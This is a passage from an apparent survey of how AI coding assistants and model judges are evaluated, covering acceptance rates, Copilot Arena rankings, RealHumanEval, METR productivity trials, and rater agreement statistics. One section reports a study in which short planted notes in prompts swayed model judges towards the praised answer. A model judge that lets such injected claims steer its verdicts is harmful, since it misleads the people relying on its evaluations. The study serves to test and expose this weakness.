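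This accuracy is surprisingly high for a program that never reads the suggestion. The most useful feature was the editor's version number, which the company explained tracks the version of the underlying model. Accepted suggestions tended to come from older versions, possibly because the model's training data fell behind the libraries developers were using. The same developers appeared in both the program's training and test data, so its accuracy would probably be lower for newcomers or at another company. Even so, a company that compares two models by acceptance rate has to assign users to them at random, because otherwise the difference in rates may come from differences between the users.

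Acceptance also depends on when a suggestion appears. *The RealHumanEval* (Mozannar, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found that participants were 3 to 10 times as likely to accept a suggestion if they had asked for it with a keyboard shortcut. Many also complained that automatic suggestions interrupted their thinking. In the Copilot logs, US users accepted 21.2% of suggestions during weekday working hours and 23.5% at weekends. Ziegler and colleagues found that users accepted more at the times when they normally programmed, and that the hour itself mattered little after allowing for these habits.

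Two studies seem to conflict on how speed affects whether developers accept suggestions. Chi and colleagues found that users of Copilot Arena, their editor extension, were less likely to accept any suggestion the longer they waited. Jiang and colleagues found that longer generation times were associated with more acceptance, and concluded that developers will wait for better code. But that association was with each developer's average wait over the previous week, and the wait for the individual suggestion made no clear difference. The association may therefore reflect which developers accept a lot of suggestions, and it is weak evidence that slowness does no harm.

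### Return statements and function calls

Developers also accept some kinds of code more readily than others. Sagtani, Mehrotra and Liu (2025), in *Improving FIM Code Completions via Context & Curriculum Based Learning*, used Cody's logs to measure how often developers accepted a suggestion and kept it for at least 30 seconds, for each kind of code at the cursor. This rate was above the programming language's average for return statements and clearly below it for `if` statements and function calls.

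They attribute this to where the necessary information is. A return statement such as the last line of `mean` mostly uses names that already appear in the function. Completing a call may require the definition of a function in another file and the types of its arguments. In one of their examples, a seven-billion-parameter model had to supply four arguments to a call and got the last one wrong, because it was a country code stored inside another object.

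Exact match seems to follow a similar pattern. Ciniselli and colleagues had already treated the conditions of `if` statements and the arguments of calls as harder blanks than the ends of lines. Sagtani and colleagues did not calculate exact match for each kind of code, so the comparison is only rough. Across models, they did find a correlation of 0.6 between acceptance rate and prefix match, a looser form of exact match. Prefix match counts an answer as correct if it begins with the reference and then continues, since an editor can cut off the extra lines.

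They also ran a two-week live test with about 350,000 suggestions per model. They took a small DeepSeek-Coder model and trained one version on harder blanks, one on blanks with relevant code from other files, and one on both. The version trained on both did best offline, where its prefix match was 1.2 to 1.8 points above the original model's, depending on the language. It also did best with users:

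| Length of suggestion | Change in acceptance rate | Change in share still there after 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| One line | +4.0% | +1.6% |
| 2 to 5 lines | +4.2% | +1.8% |
| More than 5 lines | +2.9% | +0.4% (not significant) |

The version trained on extra context came second both offline and online, and the version trained on harder blanks came third. Matching and acceptance agreed here, but the conditions made agreement more likely. The models were variants of each other and ran in the same editor with about the same delay. Also, 86% of the suggestions were a single line, where a blank often has only one sensible answer. The last row is a reason for caution about long suggestions, because developers accepted more of them with no clear gain in how much of the code they kept.

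### Two suggestions at a time

Acceptance rates are a flawed way to compare models because each model's suggestions are different and appear in different files. Copilot Arena avoids this problem by showing two models' completions for the same gap, one above the other. The developer presses Tab to accept the top one, presses Shift+Tab to accept the bottom one, or keeps typing. Each acceptance counts as a vote for the model that wrote the code. The program randomizes the order of the completions and waits until both are ready before showing them, so neither model gains by finishing first.

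Over three months, Chi and colleagues collected 11,604 votes from 1,642 users on 10 models. To turn the votes into a ranking they used the Bradley-Terry model, a standard method for ranking players from the results of their matches. It gives each model a strength β and assumes that the chance of model i beating model j is:

```
P(i beats j) = e^βi / (e^βi + e^βj)
```

A model's chance of beating another depends only on the difference between their strengths, so two equally strong models each win half the time. The estimated strengths are the ones that make the recorded votes most likely. DeepSeek Coder came first with β = 0.07 and GPT-4o mini came last with β = −0.15, so the best model should beat the worst with probability e^0.07 / (e^0.07 + e^−0.15), or about 55%.

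That is a very small margin between first and last place. One reason is that users chose the top completion 86% of the time. Because the order is random, this habit doesn't favour any model, but it narrows the gap between them. Suppose some users always take the top completion and the rest judge on merit. About 72% of the votes must then be automatic to produce the 86%, and these split evenly between any two models. The 55% would correspond to about 70% among the votes cast on merit.

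That calculation is a simplification. Chi and colleagues found that users took a median of six seconds to choose the top completion and nine seconds to choose the bottom one. Most users who chose the top completion were probably reading it, but they may have accepted it because it was good enough, without studying the other.

Longer completions also won more votes. When Chi and colleagues adjusted for length and delay, a few models in the middle changed places, but the top and bottom groups stayed the same. DeepSeek Coder and Claude 3.5 Sonnet led, with Codestral close behind. Qwen2.5-Coder and GPT-4o mini came last.

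### Why the votes disagreed with the benchmarks

The ranking had almost nothing in common with those from three coding benchmarks marked without users, LiveBench, LiveCodeBench and BigCodeBench. It was closer to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two chatbots' answers to their own questions:

| Compared with | Spearman correlation with the Copilot Arena ranking |
|---|---|
| Three benchmarks | 0.10, −0.15 and −0.10 |
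| Chatbot Arena, all questions | 0.48 |
| Chatbot Arena, coding questions | 0.62 |

Chi and colleagues think the difference comes from the work people do in an editor. Half of the requests came with more than 1,600 characters of surrounding code, and the longest 5% with more than 18,000. No HumanEval problem has more than 2,000. Users wrote in 103 programming languages, and only 18% of their work was the algorithm design that dominates many benchmarks. Most requests also had code after the cursor, while only 2.6% of the coding questions on Chatbot Arena involved filling a gap in code.

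To test these explanations, they split the votes by each feature and counted how many head-to-head results changed substantially:

| Votes split by | Share of head-to-head results that changed substantially |
|---|---|
| Type of task (web and server code or algorithms) | 31.1% |
| Length of surrounding code | 17.8% |
| Code after the cursor or not | 15.6% |
| Python or another language | 6.7% |

The type of task mattered most. Gap-filling looks like a weaker explanation, because models trained to fill gaps did not gain noticeably on requests with code after the cursor. Smaller models, such as Qwen2.5-Coder, did better on the benchmarks than with users. Chi and colleagues suspect that these models had seen too many competition-style problems in training.

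With only ten models, the correlations are very uncertain. The usual approximation gives a 95% range of about −0.6 to 0.7 for a correlation of 0.10, and about 0 to 0.9 for 0.62. The five models in the middle of the ranking also had nearly equal scores (−0.04 to −0.07), so their order was largely due to chance. The benchmarks may agree with developers' votes better than these correlations suggest.

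The data also include a vote only when the developer accepts a completion. If both models fail badly, the developer keeps typing, and the failure doesn't count against either model. If the two completions are Fill C and Fill D, the developer will probably accept Fill C, whose bug is harder to see than Fill D's. The data don't show whether the accepted code worked.

The users were volunteers who wanted free access to the models, and they voted only once for roughly every 390 suggestions served, so ranking a new model takes many suggestions. *EDIT-Bench* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) therefore used a similar extension to collect tasks for a benchmark. Developers highlighted some code and described the change they wanted, often as briefly as "fix this". From 2,672 accepted edits, programmers wrote tests for 109 problems, and translation raised the number to 540. Such a benchmark can be run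 on any new model immediately. The tasks are still ones that developers really had, but a solution is again judged by whether it passes the tests.

### Do the choices track results?

RealHumanEval measured both developers' choices and their results. Mozannar and colleagues gave 243 people, four fifths of them computing students, 35 minutes to solve as many short Python tasks as they could. The software assigned each person either no AI help or one of seven models, three that made inline suggestions and four that answered questions in a chat window. A task counted as complete when the code passed hidden tests.

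Participants without help took 400 seconds per task on average. The table compares three model families. The times combine the inline and chat versions of each:

| Model | Change in time per task | Inline suggestions accepted | Helpfulness rating out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7b | +10 seconds | 9% | 4.2 |
| CodeLlama-34b | −64 seconds | 5% | 3.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | −78 seconds | 15% | 5.1 |

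The larger CodeLlama saved almost as much time as GPT-3.5, but participants accepted a third as many of its suggestions and rated it the least helpful. The smaller CodeLlama saved no time but did better on both measures of preference. Participants complained that the larger model's inline suggestions ignored the existing code and were sometimes in the wrong programming language. Its chat answers took about ten seconds, twice as long as the other models'.

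Mozannar and colleagues conclude that preferences follow how helpful a model seems and not necessarily performance, but their data support this only weakly. Each group had around 25 to 35 people, and the gap between 5% and 9% was not statistically significant. Only GPT-3.5's time savings were significant at the 5% level, and no model significantly raised the number of tasks people completed.

The results do give some support to benchmarks. Models with better HumanEval scores generally made people faster, but not in proportion:

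| Comparison of chat models | Gain on HumanEval | Gain in speed (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-34b over CodeLlama-7b | 19% | 22.8% (2.8% to 38.7%) |
| GPT-3.5 over CodeLlama-34b | 85% | 8.3% (−11.2% to 24.6%) |

Participants did not work significantly faster with GPT-4o, the strongest of the seven models, than with GPT-3.5. The tasks may have been too easy to show a difference, since the researchers chose ones that an experienced programmer could solve in under 20 minutes. The models also did not see the task description unless the participant typed it in, which may have limited how much a better model could help.

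In RealHumanEval, how long suggestions stayed in the code was a better guide to time saved than how often people accepted them. Suggestions from GPT-3.5 and the larger CodeLlama were more often still unchanged up to a minute later than those from the smaller CodeLlama, which matched the time savings. Acceptance can mislead because people sometimes accept a suggestion only to read it with syntax highlighting, then delete it. In GitHub's earlier survey, persistence was a worse measure than acceptance, but GitHub was trying to predict how productive people felt, while RealHumanEval measured how long they took.

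### Believed speed and measured speed

If acceptance mainly reflects how productive developers feel, its value as a measure depends on whether that feeling is accurate. In early 2025, METR tested this with 16 experienced developers (*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, 2025). The developers chose 246 real tasks, averaging two hours each, from open-source projects to which they regularly contributed. METR then randomly decided, for each task, whether they could use AI tools such as the editor Cursor Pro. Because the developers had defined the tasks beforehand, they could not pick easier ones for the AI.

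The developers forecast how much AI would help before they started, and estimated afterwards how much it had helped. *IACDM* (2026), a paper on methods for AI-assisted programming, sets the three figures side by side. For a task that takes 100 minutes without AI, they mean:

| | Change in time with AI | Time for a 100-minute task |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' forecast | −24% | 76 minutes |
| Developers' belief afterwards | −20% | 80 minutes |
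| Measured | +19% | 119 minutes |

The developers were slower with AI, but even after finishing the work they believed they had been faster. The 95% interval for the slowdown is 2% to 39%, so its size is uncertain, but even a 2% slowdown is far from the 20% time saving they believed in.

The trial covered whole tasks and every kind of AI tool, so it doesn't directly show that accepted suggestions slow people down. The developers had worked on their projects for an average of five years, and someone less familiar with the code might have gained more. But the trial does show that developers can misjudge whether they are working faster or slower, as well as by how much. De Moor and colleagues cite it as a reason to doubt their own measures. They say that improving acceptance rate and similar measures mainly improves perceived productivity, and they doubt that users will keep paying for a tool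 that only makes them feel faster.

METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools and more developers. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, a forum post, quotes the results. Developers from the first trial were now an estimated 18% faster with AI (range 38% faster to 9% slower), and newly recruited developers were 4% faster (range 15% faster to 9% slower).

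METR (2026) considers these figures unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to take part if they might have to work without AI. According to *93% of developers use AI coding tools. Productivity hasn't moved*, 30% to 50% of the participants also held back some tasks because they might have to do them without AI. AI probably saves the most time on those tasks, so leaving them out makes the tools look less useful than they are. In a passage quoted in Birchtree's *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower*, METR says developers probably gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year before, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much more.

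Refusing to work without AI is a much stronger sign that developers value the tools than pressing Tab is. But the developers in the first trial also believed that AI was saving them time. METR is now redesigning the study because the developers who are most sure of the benefit are the hardest to measure.

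## How far do human judges agree, and can a model replace them?

People who judge the same code often disagree, especially about qualities such as readability. Model judges come close to a human rater on a few tasks. But in the strictest comparison so far, most model judges, including recent ones, agreed with a panel of people less than another person did.

Disagreement limits what any metric can achieve. If one programmer gives Fill B 5 out of 5 and another gives it 3 because of the temporary variable, no score can match both. The limit is easy to calculate if the raters are equally good and their errors are independent. Let r be the correlation between two raters' scores, and let k people rate each answer. Suppose a perfect metric always gives the score that a very large panel would settle on. Its correlation with the average of the k ratings still can't be expected to exceed this:

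```
ceiling = √( k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r) )
```

| Correlation between two raters | 1 rating per answer | 2 ratings | 5 ratings | 15 ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.97 |
| 0.8 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

A metric with a correlation of 0.7 might therefore be mediocre or almost perfect, depending on the raters. The table also helps explain why Mathur and colleagues, cited by Evtikhiev and Sokolov, recommend collecting at least 15 ratings of an answer before trusting its score. Dibia's group had about two ratings per answer.

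### Agreement beyond chance

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of cases in which two raters give the same verdict. It can be high for a bad reason, since two reviewers who accept nearly everything will nearly always agree, even if neither reads the code. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

```
kappa = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)
```

Here p_o is the share of cases on which the raters agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree if each kept their own totals for each verdict but assigned the verdicts at random. Kappa is 1 when the raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance.

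Suppose Ana and Ben each review the same 100 completions:

| | Ben accepts | Ben rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Ana accepts | 50 | 20 |
| Ana rejects | 10 | 20 |

Ana and Ben agree on 70 of the 100, so the observed agreement p_o is 0.70. Ana accepts 70% and Ben 60%, so by chance they would both accept 0.7 × 0.6 = 42% and both reject 0.3 × 0.4 = 12%, which makes the chance agreement p_e 0.54. Kappa is (0.70 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54), or about 0.35, much lower than the raw agreement of 70%.

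Kappa can also look too low. If two judges rate 100 completions, both accept 90, and each rejects five that the other accepts, they agree 90% of the time but kappa is −0.05. With so few rejections, chance alone would produce about 90% agreement. A kappa from a set of mostly good code therefore isn't comparable with one from a balanced set. For more than two raters or for graded scales, researchers often use Krippendorff's alpha, which is interpreted the same way.

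Few of the human studies described so far report either figure. In Dibia and colleagues' study of value ratings, two raters gave the same grade half the time and were within one point of each other three quarters of the time. The maintainers in METR's study accepted only 68% of the human patches that their own projects had merged. Two of the researchers working with Sun and colleagues judged whether completions followed a written instruction, and their agreement was 0.69, but the paper doesn't name the coefficient. The 3% of equivalent answers that Ciniselli's group found may be too low, because their second check could remove answers from the list but not add any.

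### What raters are asked, and who they are

He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, reanalysed ratings from three earlier studies, two of them about text that describes code. Agreement varied greatly with the question:

| What people rated | Raters per item | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Does a summary cover what the code does? | 3 | 0.75 |
| Does a developer's note on a change say why? | 6 | 0.69 |
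| Does the note say what changed? | 6 | 0.57 |
| Is the summary concise? | 3 | 0.52 |
| Is the summary fluent? | 3 | 0.50 |
| Is a Java method readable? | 9 | 0.23 |

The averages combine easy items with contested ones. On nearly half of the notes, the six raters' grades differed by two or more points on a five-point scale. The nine people who rated readability were computer science students, and experienced developers might have agreed more. Still, agreement of 0.23 is reason for caution about verdicts on style. METR's "code quality" rejections are the ones most likely to change with a different maintainer.

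A rubric, a written list of what each grade means, should help raters agree, because they no longer have to decide what counts. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Replace Human Evaluators?*, gave their two raters criteria for every grade from 1 to 5 on two aspects of each answer, and the raters then gave an overall grade. Their overall grades correlated at 0.74 to 0.86. None of these studies gave the same people the same code with and without a rubric, so the rubric's effect is a guess. A rubric can also produce agreement by settling in advance a question on which competent people differ, as FrontierCode's blocking criteria do.

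### Does knowing that AI wrote the code change the rating?

The evidence is mixed on whether raters penalise AI use, and the penalty may depend on whether they use AI themselves. *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026) summarises the studies that found a penalty. Gai and colleagues found that reviewers at a large Chinese technology company rated engineers who had used AI 9% less competent, and nearly all of the penalty came from reviewers who hadn't adopted AI. Before current language models, Huang and colleagues found that programmers rejected patches more often when they were labelled as machine-written.

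Butler and colleagues ran a test with 447 Microsoft engineers in late 2025. Each engineer reviewed the same four pieces of code. For each piece, the software randomly labelled the author as junior or senior and as having used AI or not. The AI label lowered ratings of the author's competence by 0.03 on a standardised scale (95% interval −0.13 to 0.06), which rules out an effect as large as Gai's. But the engineers rated identical code as lower in quality, less readable and less secure when the author was labelled junior.

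Almost 98% of these engineers used AI to write code, so the result may not carry over to a sceptical open-source project. Some may also have overlooked the AI label, which was part of a short message beside the code. The engineers mentioned AI in 28 of 238 pieces of feedback on labelled code and in 7 of 236 on unlabelled code.

Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, describe another experiment, in which Singh and colleagues asked 385 developers whether to accept a proposed revision. Labeling the revision as AI-written made no detectable difference, but developers accepted more wrong revisions when the code was complex.

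Developers say they are much stricter than that. In the survey of 239 practitioners by Rahman and colleagues, 61% said they require more evidence for AI-written pull requests. If some doubt remained, 44% would block an AI change and 19% a human one. Roy asked practitioners about revisions that had already passed the automated checks. For changes that reorganise code without altering its behaviour, 146 people were less willing to accept the AI revision and 21 were more willing. Roy treats the gap as an upper limit, because the question about AI always came second and mentioned extra human explanation. Asking for a direct comparison probably invites people to report a difference. In a real project, an AI label may also suggest that nobody will answer questions about the code, a concern that doesn't arise in an experiment.

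The safe choice in a rating study is to hide the author's identity and rank, and any AI involvement, for every question, unlike in Dibia's study.

### How well do programmers spot bugs by reading?

Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, asked 86 Python programmers to judge model-written assertions, which are short checks on a function's result. The assertions were for 26 HumanEval functions, with one right and one wrong assertion for each. The programmers also saw the function, which they could assume was correct.

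One problem asks for a function that returns the sorted common elements of two lists, without repeats. ChatGPT's faulty answer to this problem had passed the original tests. The wrong assertion looks reasonable, but its expected output keeps repeated elements from the first list. For the lists `[1, 1, 2]` and `[1, 4]`, the expected output is `[1, 1]`, so the correct result, `[1]`, fails.

The programmers judged 74% of the right assertions correctly and 49% of the wrong ones, so they accepted about half of the wrong assertions. They were equally confident in both cases, at about 4 out of 5. With equal numbers of right and wrong assertions, these rates give an accuracy of about 62%, or a kappa of only 0.23 between the programmers' judgments and the truth. English explanations didn't help overall, and poor ones made the programmers more confident than no explanation did.

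Ordinary code may be easier to check than assertions, which are dense and which many programmers rarely write, but reviewers also miss bugs in real code changes. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) cites a study of Mozilla in which 54% of reviews missed bugs in the changes they approved. *The End of Code Review* (2026), which argues for replacing human inspection, cites earlier work at Microsoft that found reviews rarely catch deep logic errors and mainly help with maintainability and sharing knowledge. In Butler's experiment, some engineers left no comments on code with planted bugs, and the researchers had to require a comment partway through.

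Many developers don't read AI-generated code closely. In *Why Johnny Can't Vibe*, a 2026 survey of 116 people, a quarter said they read every line of AI code before running it, and all but one had accepted AI code that later turned out to have a subtle bug. Those who more often accepted code because it "looks right" also reported more such bugs. These are people's recollections, so they can't show how often developers accept buggy code.

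### How a model judge works

The grading prompt for a model judge contains the task, the answer to be graded, the criteria and the format of the verdict, and a program then extracts the grade from the reply. The researcher decides whether to include a reference solution or test results, and whether to let the judge run code.

Sun and colleagues needed a judge because their most realistic blanks had no tests. They searched GitHub for places where a developer had left a note about missing code and had later replaced the note with the code. That gave them 100 blanks, each with a real instruction and a reference solution. Their judge, a model called MiMo-V2.5, received the instruction, the code on both sides of the gap, the reference and the completion. It graded on this scale, shortened here:

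| Grade | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 5 | Does the same thing as the reference |
| 4 | Follows the instruction in another valid way |
| 3 | Partly follows it, or has clear flaws |
| 2 | Related but mostly wrong |
| 1 | Unrelated, empty or contrary to the instruction |

For the gap in `mean`, Fill B should get a 5 because it does the same thing as the reference. Fill C should get a 3, but the judge can't run the code, so it will only give that score if it notices the extra slash. The scale also slightly favours the developer's own solution, because another valid approach loses a point.

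Models trained to follow instructions scored higher on both the judge's grades and edit similarity. But for one version of DeepSeek-Coder, extra training raised edit similarity from 43.7 to 45.3 while lowering the average grade from 2.43 to 2.33. Sun and colleagues do not report comparing the judge's grades with human ones, so it is hard to say which score to trust for such a small change.

### Judges compared with two human raters

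Wang and colleagues tested nine judging methods on three tasks: translating code between languages, writing a function from a description, and summarising code in English. Twelve code models produced 450 answers, 150 per task. The study compared the judging methods with the average of the overall grades given by two human raters, who had the reference solutions.

Some of the methods compared vectors, as CodeBERTScore does, and others used the probability a model gives to the text. Neither kind came close to the human grades. The best methods simply asked a large model for a grade, without showing it the reference. The table gives Pearson correlations with the average human grade. The second column is a calculation from the two raters' correlation with each other, and estimates how well a third person of the same standard would have done:

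| Task | Third person (estimate) | Best judge | Best text-similarity score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translating code | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.34 |
| Writing code | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| Summarising code | 0.79 | 0.26 | 0.47 |

Wang and colleagues call the results for translating and writing code near-human. That is fair for translation, where the judge can compare the new program with the original. Text-similarity metrics do worse there because the reference often does the job differently. For writing code, however, the best judge, DeepSeek-V2.5, beat METEOR by only 0.03, a gap well within the noise for 150 answers. GPT-4o, with the same simple prompt, reached 0.57, below METEOR.

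GPT-4o favored detail when scoring summaries. It gave full marks to one long, step-by-step summary that human raters scored 2.75 out of 5 because the task called for a short description. These results rely on the judgments of two people, and the models are from 2024.

Wang and colleagues also had the judges choose the better of two answers, then repeated the question with the answers swapped. They report that the best judges mostly changed their verdict, but their figures are inconsistent. On translation, one GPT-4o method kept its verdict for 17% of the pairs and was right 65% of the time. If it changed its verdict on the other 83%, at most one of the two verdicts on each of those pairs could have been right, which limits its overall accuracy to about 59%. The 17% may instead count how often the judge chose the same position, in which case a low figure would mean the judge was mostly consistent.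 The study is therefore weak evidence that order matters.

### A fairer comparison with people

He and colleagues noticed that many published comparisons of model judges with people favour the model. Researchers usually compare the model with the median of several people's ratings, which smooths out individual quirks, but compare people with each other one by one. On readability, a judge built on Mistral Large had an agreement of 0.28 with the median of nine raters, which seems better than the raters' agreement of 0.23 with each other. When He and colleagues compared each rater with the median of the other eight, agreement among people rose to 0.40.

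They applied this test to the best judge from each original study and to three newer models. The figures are Krippendorff's alpha:

| Task | A person against the other raters | Original study's judge | Claude Opus 4.8 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does a summary cover the code? (Java) | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| Does it cover the code? (Python) | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.46 |
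| Does a note say what changed? | 0.65 | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Does it say why? | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Is the code readable? | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.17 |

The newer models didn't consistently improve on the old ones. But He and colleagues reused the older judges' prompts word for word, and a prompt written for the new models might do better. The judging method can matter too. On readability, two methods that combine several verdicts from a smaller GPT model reached 0.52 and 0.46, no worse than a person, though one of them did very badly on the notes about changes.

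Model judges often appear to outperform people on the most contested items. GPT-4-turbo, for instance, agreed with the median human rating on disputed summaries far better than the raters agreed with each other. When He and colleagues repeated the analysis with a human rater in the model's place, that rater showed a similar advantage. This happens because researchers select these items after the raters happen to disagree on them, so almost anyone outside the panel will appear closer to the median.

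### Judges that notes can sway

Model judges also react to information unrelated to the code. In *Bias in the Loop*, Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026) showed three model judges pairs of answers, one good and one bad, and added a short note about each answer to the prompt. One note claimed that 90% of developers preferred the first answer's style, and another that the first answer followed an expert handbook. The code stayed the same, and each pair appeared in both orders.

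Several kinds of note pushed the judges towards whichever answer the note praised, so accuracy rose when that was the good answer and fell when it wasn't. The largest drop for a GPT-based judge was from 77.5% to 62.5%, on writing tests, after a note praised one answer for rich formatting and entertaining trivia. The other two judges were small open models, one of which gave a verdict in the required format only about 44% of the time. Zhao and colleagues planted the notes, but pull requests are full of similar claims, many of them written by agents.

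### Do judges catch wrong code?

The main weakness of model judges in assessing whether code is correct seems to be that they reject correct programs. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) had five models judge short programs from HumanEval, MBPP and QuixBugs (a set of small programs with bugs) without running them. The models rejected a substantial share of the correct programs, and more elaborate prompts made this worse. Some also accepted a fair number of buggy programs, especially from QuixBugs.

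A later replication, *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026), used benchmark labels that researchers had audited, because a wrong label can make a correct judgment look like an error. When the prompt asked for an explanation and a fix, the models accepted 0.8% of the buggy programs and rejected 16% of the correct ones. If 10 of 100 programs were buggy, a reviewer with these error rates would catch nearly all 10 but also reject about 14 of the 90 correct ones, so most of its rejections would be mistakes. If 30 were buggy, about a quarter of its rejections would be mistakes.

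The programmers in Kaufman and Murali's study made the opposite error, accepting half of the wrong assertions. The tasks are too different to compare the results directly, but programmers and models may complement each other. A model that rejects too much can point a programmer to the lines worth checking, if the programmer is willing to put up with false alarms.

### Agents and engineers on the same benchmark

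OpenAI's July 2026 audit of SWE-Bench Pro also lets us compare AI agents with engineers on a harder question, whether a benchmark task is broken. Of the 286 suspicious tasks, the agents marked 200 as broken (27.4% of the whole benchmark) and the engineers marked 249 (34.1%). Where the agents had named a type of fault, the engineers' labels overlapped with theirs in 74% of cases.

Totals like these are weak evidence of agreement on individual tasks. Of the same 286 tasks, the agents marked 200 and the engineers marked 249. Kappa would be 0.51 if the engineers marked all of the agents' tasks, and −0.22 if the overlap was as small as possible. OpenAI reports that "not broken" was never the engineers' most common label for a flagged task, which supports the higher figure. Some of the agreement may come from the engineers consulting the automatic analysis, which they could do after forming their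 own view.

The engineers were also more likely to give a task several labels. OpenAI concludes that the agents were conservative and undercounted faults, which assumes that the engineers were right. For many of these tasks, writing a different correct solution and running the test on it would be a better check than either opinion of whether the test rejects correct code.

### When people are the right standard

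A model judge that agreed perfectly with Kaufman and Murali's programmers would approve half of the wrong assertions. For questions with a factual answer, such as whether `mean([1, 2])` returns 1.5, agreement with people is the wrong target. Researchers should check a judge for these questions against test results, preferably audited ones, and report its false passes and false fails separately.

People's opinions are the standard for readability and usefulness, since code is readable only if people can read it. A model judge therefore needs to be compared with several raters like those who will work with the code. Averaging the raters' grades can mislead. If half of a team gives Fill B a 5 and the other half gives it a 1, the average is 3, a grade that nobody gave. To avoid this, He and colleagues propose a score that compares the judge with individual raters and gives more weight to items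 on which the raters agree. The score is 0 for random grading and 1 for a judge that agrees with people as much as they agree with each other.

Deciding whether to merge a patch involves both kinds of question, and a judge that answers them together can make avoidable factual errors. In Shi and colleagues' work on automated bug repair, a judge rejected 219 of 504 patches that had passed the tests for the bug. For five patches, it reported compilation errors, although the code had to compile to pass those tests.
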